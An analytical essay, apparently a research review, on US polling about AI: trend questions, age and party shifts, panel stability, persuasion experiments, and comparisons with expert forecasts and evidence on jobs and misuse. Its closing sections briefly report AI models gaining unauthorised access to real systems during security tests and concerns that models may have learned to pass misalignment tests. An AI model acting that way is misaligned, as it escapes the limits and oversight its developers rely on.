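None of these polls measures salience, which is how much AI matters to people when nobody has brought it up. Pollsters usually measure it with an open question. Gallup, for example, has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country without suggesting any. As late as 2025, usually no more than one or two in a hundred named AI or technology. The share may have risen since, because data centres became an issue in the 2026 election campaigns.

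A low share of people naming AI in an open question would not prove that the concern in other polls is false. Suppose there are 20 problems, 80 percent of people are concerned about each, and everyone names one of their concerns at random. Each problem would then get about 5 percent of the answers. A politician can use the direct question to learn whether voters dislike AI, but needs the open one to learn whether AI will change their votes. In NBC's poll, fewer people rated one party as better on AI than did so on any other issue in the survey, which indirectly suggests that many voters had not yet connected AI with their choice of party.

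Asking people to choose from a list falls somewhere between asking a direct question and an open one. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in August 2025, people picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. The most common choices were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent). AI was not in the top three, although the survey was about AI. A year later, Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about AI and human survival. Some of the difference may be a real change of opinion, but a person can also be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone.

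Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* has people talk about AI at length in their own words. The polling firm argues, correctly, that multiple-choice questions reduce people's contradictory views to a single figure, though it also sells the alternative. Recorded speech can show whether people who say they are concerned mean their electricity bill or the end of the world. It can't show how much people worry about AI compared with rent or health care, because the interviewer has chosen the subject.

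### Findings that hold across questions

The most stable result is that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults on a random panel said so in late September 2026, while 8 percent said it was moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent and 2 percent for February, and an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 percent and 2 percent. The surveys used different panels and partly different answer options, but their results are within eight points of each other.

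The close match between 64 and 63 percent is partly luck. Pew offered "not sure", and 16 percent chose it. Without them, Pew's "too quickly" share rises to 75 percent (63 / 84), 11 points above the September figure. If opinion had stayed the same, nearly all of Pew's unsure people would have had to choose "about right" or "too slowly" in September. They might choose "about right" because it sounds like a safe answer, but it is hard to see why so many would choose "too slowly". Both polls show a majority for "too fast" or "too quickly", whether or not Pew's unsure respondents are counted.

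Expectations about jobs are nearly as consistent. Gallup found that 79 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 71 percent for Pew, 70 percent for Quinnipiac and 65 percent for CBS, although Gallup asked about the next ten years and Pew about the next 20. Annenberg's figure was lower, at 58 percent, but it asked about the "impact" on employment and offered "equal" as an answer.

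The share expecting more jobs varies more proportionally, from 5 percent in Pew's poll to 18 percent in CBS's. CBS offered no "not sure" answer, but that explains only part of the gap. If the 14 percent who were unsure in Pew's poll had split evenly among the other three answers, its 5 percent would have risen to about 10. The rest of the gap may come from the opt-in sample or the exact wording. Even in the CBS poll, over three times as many people expected fewer jobs as expected more.

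## Repeated polls and experiments on how stable AI attitudes are

The best evidence on whether people's answers about AI change from year to year comes from trend questions, which pollsters repeat in the same words. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results as percentages.

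| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

### One jump and a plateau

Concern rose by 14 points between the second and third surveys, far too much to be sampling error, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* links the rise to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but Pew found no jump when it interviewed people two weeks later. The rise came during the next seven months, when many people first tried a chatbot, OpenAI released GPT-4, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Annual surveys can't separate the effects of these events.

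A different American survey found a rise over the same period. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in late 2021, when the survey first ran, with 1,232 respondents. They also became more likely to think that AI has a mind and more concerned about how people treat it, so they were not simply turning against AI.

Pew worded its question differently in 2021, beginning with a definition and asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of AI. It keeps the 2021 result in its trend and explains the difference in a footnote. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, which uses a British government tracker on data and AI, leaves out the tracker's 2021 wave because its questions did not match the later ones.

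The change in wording matters little, because the December 2022 survey already used the present wording and its result was only one point higher. The jump came between two surveys with identical questions. The new wording might have lowered measured concern in 2022 by about as much as actual concern had risen, but that would be quite a coincidence. Pew also began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024, where earlier surveys had been entirely online, and the results hardly changed then either.

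The rise from 50 to 52 percent in the last year is too small to count as a change. The margin of error was 1.6 points in 2025 (Mahoning Matters) and 1.8 points in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the margin for the difference between the two surveys is about 2.4 points (√(1.6² + 1.8²)).

Because of rounding, the actual rise could be anywhere from one to three points, which adds some uncertainty. Pew draws its samples from one panel, so some people may have answered both surveys, which would make the margin of error slightly narrower. A journalist could fairly write that concern had not fallen, but not that it had risen.

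These margins cover only sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 86 percent among the panel members sampled in June 2026, but only 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who avoid such panels are more pessimistic about technology, all six figures are too low, but probably by similar amounts, so the trend is more reliable than the figures themselves.

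The plateau may partly come from the question, because people who are already more concerned than excited would give the same answer if they grew more worried. Answers to other trend questions changed more. The share of Pew's respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 and then returned to 39 percent. In 2025, the share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited was also at its lowest since the jump, but it had dipped by only two points. Someone looking only at Gallup's results that year could have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI.

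*Support for AI Development* (2024) reports on a daily poll from 2024 in which American adults' support for further AI development barely changed, and any change was downwards.

The way researchers summarise a trend can hide even a large jump. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) lists an average answer to Pew's question of 2.272 for 2021 and 2.274 for August 2024, as if nothing had happened. These averages match what one gets by coding "more excited" as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally" as 3:

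2021: 0.18 × 1 + 0.37 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.27

2024: 0.11 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 + 0.38 × 3 = 2.27

The codes follow the order of the answers in the questionnaire, which puts the middle position, "equally", last. People who moved from "equally" to "more concerned" lowered the average, and people who moved from "more excited" to "more concerned" raised it, so the two changes cancelled out.

### Age groups and parties

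The overall percentage of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, partly because younger and older people moved in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage for each age group.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
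| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in the last two years. McClain and Park concentrate on this group, but the fall among people aged 50 to 64, from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, is almost as striking. If under-30s are a fifth of adults and people aged 50 to 64 are a quarter, the 13-point rise among under-30s since 2023 added about 2.6 points to the national figure (0.2 × 13), and the 12-point fall in the older group lowered it by about 3 (0.25 × 12).

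Neither change comes mainly from people moving between age groups. The 50-to-64 group spans 15 years, so about a fifth of its members in 2026 had been 47 to 49 in 2023. Judging by the 2023 figures for neighbouring age groups, these newcomers seem to have been about 12 points less concerned than the people they replaced. That would lower the group's figure by only about 2.4 points (0.2 × 12), so most of the 12-point fall must come from people who changed their answers. Among under-30s, the quarter who were newcomers would have had to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced to explain the whole rise.

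Age groups are much smaller than the full sample. If Pew interviewed 400 people under 30 each time, a change would have to exceed about seven points to be clearly more than chance. The 16-point rise since 2024 is well above that, but the latest rise, from 47 to 55, is only just above it.

Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that young adults had also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI in health and medicine would help patients. That question was part of the same June 2026 survey, so an unusual sample of young people would have affected both results.

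It is less clear which age group is most negative. In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years, only 30 percent of that group expected a negative impact, compared with 47 percent of adults under 30. Older people may feel uneasy about AI in daily life but still expect the country to benefit from it, or they may care less about distant effects.

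Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI. In 2021 Republicans were ahead by roughly 15 points, according to Tech Brew. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) puts the share of Democrats at 31 percent in 2021, 46 in 2023 and 51 in 2025. The share of Republicans fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 in 2025. In 2026 the figures were 56 percent for Democrats and 49 for Republicans. The national figure held steady from 2023 to 2026, while the Democratic share rose by ten points and the Republican share fell by ten.

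The change of government is the most obvious explanation for Democrats' declining opinion of AI. In an annual poll on companies' reputations described by the Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans saw AI companies about equally favourably in 2024. By 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, after two years in which a new administration had promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in confidence that the US government can regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 percent trusted the United States.

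Both parties were watching the same technology, so changes in AI alone can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. Concern seems to depend partly on who is in charge of AI. That could be reasonable, since a person might worry more about a powerful technology if they distrust the government that controls it. But comparing 2023 with 2025 can't show whether Republicans' concern began to fall before or after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some people may also have changed party while keeping their views on AI.

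### Stable totals and changing answers

An unchanged poll result can also hide many changes by individuals. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 people are concerned about AI. If 150 of them stop being concerned and 150 others start, the total is still 52 percent, although 30 percent of people have changed their answers. In the most extreme case, all 480 unconcerned people could start being concerned while 480 of the others stopped, so 96 percent would have changed their answers without changing the total.

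Researchers have to question the same people at least twice to find out how many change their attitudes, which is as unusual in research on AI as it was in research on computer anxiety. The British tracker recruited different people each time. Pew's panel makes repeated interviews possible, but its surveys are hard to use this way because few of their AI questions recur. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning* counted nine topics that Pew had covered in more than one of four surveys between 2021 and 2024. Only two appeared in three of the surveys, which was too few for the paper's intended statistical model of change.

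The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults from its random panel in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years was 42 percent the first time and 40 percent the second, a difference well within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64.

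That correlation can be turned into a rough share of people who changed sides. If opinions are bell-shaped and a researcher splits people at the middle on both occasions, the share who stay in the same half is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.64 this gives 72 percent, so about 28 percent would have crossed the middle in four months, close to the 30 percent in the invented example. Many of them could have moved only a little, for instance from "equal" to "somewhat negative".

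The Computer Anxiety Index had higher retest correlations, even over a whole semester, but its total combines 26 items, so errors in individual answers partly cancel out. If Annenberg had averaged two equally good questions whose errors were unrelated, the correlation would have been about 0.78 (2 × 0.64 / 1.64), so 0.64 is fairly good for a single question.

It also leaves out people who were unsure. Annenberg calculated it from 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably excluding the roughly 12 percent who answered "not sure" at least once. Only 8 or 9 percent were unsure in each survey, so about 5 percent were unsure both times, and another 7 percent had an opinion in one survey but not the other.

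### Nonattitudes

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse offered an explanation for changes of this sort. He used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, which asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap.

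Converse concluded that some people had a firm opinion and kept it. The rest had none but answered anyway, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant, and their answers, which he called nonattitudes, were close to random. If the random answers have the same average and spread as the real ones, the correlation between any two interviews equals the share of people with a firm opinion. Taken literally, Annenberg's correlation of 0.64 would mean that about a third of those who gave an answer on AI's impact had no settled view of it.

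Christopher Achen, another political scientist, disputed this reading in 1975. He argued that most voters had stable opinions and that vague questions measured them badly. Someone who expects AI to be good for medicine and bad for jobs could answer Annenberg's general question differently in March and June without changing any belief.

A third interview would help separate real change from noise. If people's opinions drift a little between interviews and the question measures them without error, the correlation between the first and third interviews should be about 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41. If opinions are fixed and the changes come only from noise, the correlation should still be about 0.64. A result between the two would mean there was both real change and noise. Researchers still could not easily tell whether the noise came from random answers, as Converse argued, or vague questions, as Achen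 argued, without asking people how sure they were or what they had been thinking of.

Random answers largely cancel out in a total, so they can't explain every result. Opposition to building new data centres near people's homes rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys, though individual answers were no more stable on this than on AI's general impact (a correlation of 0.55). Opposition rose in both parties and every age group, and most among people aged 65 and over, from 41 to 57 percent. People changed their minds in the same direction, probably because of something they had seen or heard, while their general expectations of AI hardly changed.

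The data centre result also shows that interviewing the same people again can measure change more precisely. When Annenberg treated the two surveys as separate samples, the increase was 11.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.9. When it calculated each person's own change, the increase was 12.5 points, with a margin of about 3.6. The second margin is smaller because comparing people with their own earlier answers reduces the noise from differences between people.

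Comparisons between groups can still mislead if people move from one group to another. Among Annenberg's heavy users of AI, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 34 to 29 percent, while among non-users it rose from 46 to 54 percent. This may not mean that the views of users and non-users were diverging, because Annenberg grouped people in each survey by how much they had used AI in the past month, and the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253. If people who expected harm gave up AI between the surveys, both figures would have moved this way without anybody changing their mind about its impact.

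Measurement error can also make extreme opinions seem to soften, just as people with unusually high anxiety scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* addressed this problem in studies of other political and social attitudes. One study used up to 13 yearly surveys of about 13,000 people in the Netherlands, because more measurements make it easier to tell a lasting change from one unusual answer.

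Opinions can also seem to soften because critics drop out, as anxious students did from computer courses. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes yearly interviews about AI with museum staff, 23 people in 2023 and 19 by 2026. Both researchers who worked on the museums' collections had left before 2025, and one of them had been among the strongest critics of AI. Resistance seemed to weaken in later years, perhaps partly because this critic was gone. According to the study, the yearly interviews may also have made people pay more attention to AI or tell a neat story of personal growth. Annenberg lost only 7 percent of its panel in four months, so dropout is a smaller concern there.

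IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave3 Survey* is one of six surveys in one year that invite the same people, through Prolific, about every two months. They ask about people's use of AI, their attitudes to it and their knowledge of it. Six surveys would be enough to apply the three-interview test several times, though only to people who signed up for online studies.

### Experiments that try to change opinions

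Researchers can also test how firmly people hold their opinions by giving them arguments and seeing whether those opinions change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes such a test, held at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

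Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range.

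Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times. Of the others, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. If these 35 changes had been random, with up and down equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 17,000 times. So the evening affected people's answers, but it might have changed what they believed or only what they felt they should say after hearing a persuasive speaker. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a week later.

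The audience was also far from typical. Its average estimate was around 50 percent before the talk, whereas a 2023 survey of AI researchers found an average of 16 percent and a median of 5 percent for a similar question without the clause about unimpeded development. Just half of those present answered both times. If the other half had not changed their estimates, the average for the whole room would have risen by only about three points.

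Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. This would fit with people holding their opinions more loosely when they have less information. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People impressed by the talk might have rated their earlier knowledge lower as a result, and people unmoved by it might have rated theirs higher, which would exaggerate the pattern.

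A randomised experiment avoids several of these problems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether descriptions that make AI sound human, for instance that nobody understands how models "think", change what people think of it. They recruited Americans through Prolific and randomly gave each person one of five packets of articles. Four packets described either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike language. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risks. After excluding people who did poorly on a reading test, they had 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

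Humanlike language made little or no difference to opinions on subjects such as job replacement, loss of control and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. When the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. With about 360 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

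The Doomsday articles did change some opinions. After reading them, people rated AI's effect on society less favourably. The question was the same both times, and the results were about 147,000 times more likely if there was a real change than if there was none. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but this result is weaker because the questions on testing were different before and after the reading. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

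Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, although the other four groups answered the same questions and could have served as a comparison. The articles had little or no effect on opinions about AI replacing human work, and the evidence for an effect on opinions about loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd for texts about catastrophic risk. Readers may have taken away a general sense that AI is bad rather than the specific arguments.

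Neither study shows how long the changes lasted, which matters most for interpreting Pew's plateau. Americans presumably encountered many warnings about AI between 2023 and 2026, yet the national figure stayed the same. If each warning had moved people as much as the Doomsday packet did and the effect had lasted, concern should have climbed steadily. The effects may fade, reassuring news and useful tools may offset them, or most people who were open to the warnings may already have been concerned by 2023. Researchers could test the first possibility cheaply by asking the same participants the same questions a month later.

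## Comparisons of public fear of AI with expert judgement and events

Concern about AI has stayed at about the same level since 2023, but polls alone can't show whether that level is reasonable. That requires a separate measure of the risk, such as the judgement of people who work on AI, or the effects AI has had so far on workers, on its users and through its use by criminals.

### The same questions for the public and for experts

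In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

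| Percent who | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| Feel more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24 | 76 |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
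| Are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

The public and experts were far apart on jobs and on AI in general, but they agreed about inaccurate information and bias. AI systems already had those two faults in 2024, so people could judge them from experience or the news. Questions about jobs required a forecast, and the public's was more pessimistic. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which American voters thought large-scale risks to society were more likely and more harmful than experts did.

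The experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting fewer jobs for them, compared with 33 percent of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Perhaps people judge the risk to an occupation by what they have seen AI do, and in 2024 far more of them had seen a chatbot write a song than had seen a self-driving truck.

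Pew did not weight the expert sample, because the makeup of the whole population of AI experts is unknown. The mix of men and women in the sample therefore affects the total, since 63 percent of the men expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and only 36 percent of the women did. The total of 56 percent implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 50 percent, still roughly three times the public's 17 percent.

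A newer survey found a smaller gap between experts and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Among the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. Among the public, 42 percent did, compared with 17 percent in Pew's survey. Wording and timing may explain part of this difference. Members of the public who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys are probably also more interested in AI than most people.

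The public in the same panel was less hopeful than the experts about AI's effects, but also expected AI to matter less. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. This rules out the explanation that the public is more pessimistic because it imagines AI advancing faster than experts do.

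### Disagreement among experts

Experts also disagree widely with one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Almost any estimate from a member of the public would therefore agree with that of some experts.

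Larger surveys don't settle the matter, because their results depend on who answers and what they think of the questions. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, got 2,778 responses from about 20,000 invitations, or 14 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the viewpoint of people worried about extinction for granted. If many other sceptics also declined, the median is too high.

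Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, which found that existential threat was not their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation.

A study from late 2025 gave much more alarming results. Its organisers questioned 272 experts in three rounds, a procedure called a Delphi study. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

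1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent

The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but it is still startling for a five-year forecast. It is high partly because a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

Most experts have some stake in AI because their careers depend on it. Three quarters of Pew's experts expected it to benefit them personally. Their employers may also influence their views. Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. This difference doesn't show which group was right, since company staff know more about their employers and also have more reason to defend them.

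Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Minsky and Simon expected thinking machines decades too early, but recent forecasts of what AI can do have often been too slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The 2026 panel's median expert expected the best model to manage tasks of 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. The median expert also gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. That is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so even at one doubling a year, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

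Forecasts of AI's economic effects have sometimes been too high. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Knowing how AI models work is therefore of limited help in predicting unemployment.

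Expert opinion also changes. Pew surveyed its experts in 2024. By September 2026, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a number of researchers and company leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon.

### Jobs

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 71 percent of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Economists can't test that forecast until 2046, but they can check whether the losses have begun.

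*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence, using the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. But in occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

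Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. If young workers in exposed occupations would normally make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall lowers total employment by about 0.4 percent, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

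Other studies are broadly consistent with a fall in hiring that has not yet raised unemployment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily has not differed significantly from that at other firms. Fairlie and Wu compared American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Graduates who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may be taking other work, so hiring in those occupations could fall without raising unemployment. EconoTimes reports in *Economists Test AI as Effects on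 Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) that a Yale analysis of 14 October also found no clear link between AI and employment.

*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. Only about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent linked a promotion to it. The 3 percent is about 38 people, and careless responses inflate rare answers like this one. But the figure leaves out graduates whom nobody hired, because they had no job to lose. At 3 percent every three and a half years, about 17 percent of workers would lose a job to AI over 20 years, although many would find other work.

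It is therefore too early to say whether the feared loss of jobs has happened, beyond an early sign among young workers. McClain and Park's figures by age already allow a test of whether people worry more where the hazard is larger. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, but by three points among people aged 50 to 64. Worry therefore rose most in the age group where the payroll records show a problem. This evidence is weakened, however, because the level of worry is almost the same for everyone under 65 and the poll asked about the country's jobs, not the respondent's own.

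### Misuse by people

There is now little doubt that people misuse AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the company had found an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

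One weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from a company describing its own product. A company sees only the attempts it detects, and it may prefer to publicise the ones it stopped. A gap in the filters also doesn't mean that anyone exploited it. The evidence shows that misuse happens but not how common it is, and the worst misuse people fear, an attack with mass casualties, has not happened.

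Researchers would find it hard to test whether the people most at risk from AI worry most, since the victims of an attack on a hospital or a power company may never have used it. But researchers can compare hazards with each other. In the autumn 2026 polls, more Americans picked misuse by people than autonomous agents as their greater concern, and more saw a high risk of AI hacking than of extinction. In both cases the better documented danger worried more people. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) mentions a similar result from a 2023 survey of 122 Germans, who considered cybersecurity the most serious concern and threats to people's careers unlikely.

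### Harm to users

Chatbots can harm their users, for instance by giving false medical advice or replacing friends. Experts take these worries seriously. In the 2026 panel, 68 percent of the experts and 67 percent of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Two years earlier, the public had been 20 percentage points more likely than Pew's experts to be highly concerned about a loss of human connection. Expecting a harm is different from being highly concerned about it, so these results don't show that experts changed their minds. But the public's view on this subject is now common among experts.

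The evidence on actual harm is more limited. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many vulnerable people therefore talk to chatbots, but the estimate does not measure whether the conversations help or harm them. In a four-week experiment published in March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave almost 1,000 people different versions of a chatbot. Those who used it most each day were lonelier at the end. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Studies of early internet users had much the same problem.

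Because some of the feared harms would show within months, researchers could already test for them by randomly giving some people more or less access to a chatbot and following them for a year. Data on who worries most already exist. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, although most of them use chatbots. They are as likely to think that chatbots hurt their creativity as that chatbots help it. Their worry can't easily be explained by inexperience with the technology.

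### Loss of human control

The best outside evidence on loss of control comes from reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. It had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

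They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or training. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

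Outsiders could check only part of the evidence. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). More basically, Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies test models for misalignment, but training may have taught the models to do well on the tests.

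Smaller failures of control have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. These cases show that AI systems can do unintended damage, but they are far less serious than humanity losing control.

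The absence of a catastrophe so far provides very little evidence about the risk. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through four years without one would be 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, compared with 100 percent if there were no risk. Comparing people's worry with their exposure doesn't help either, because everyone is about equally exposed to human extinction. METR's conclusion doesn't contradict the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction, because it covered only one company's models at one date.

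### Why the computer precedent is weak

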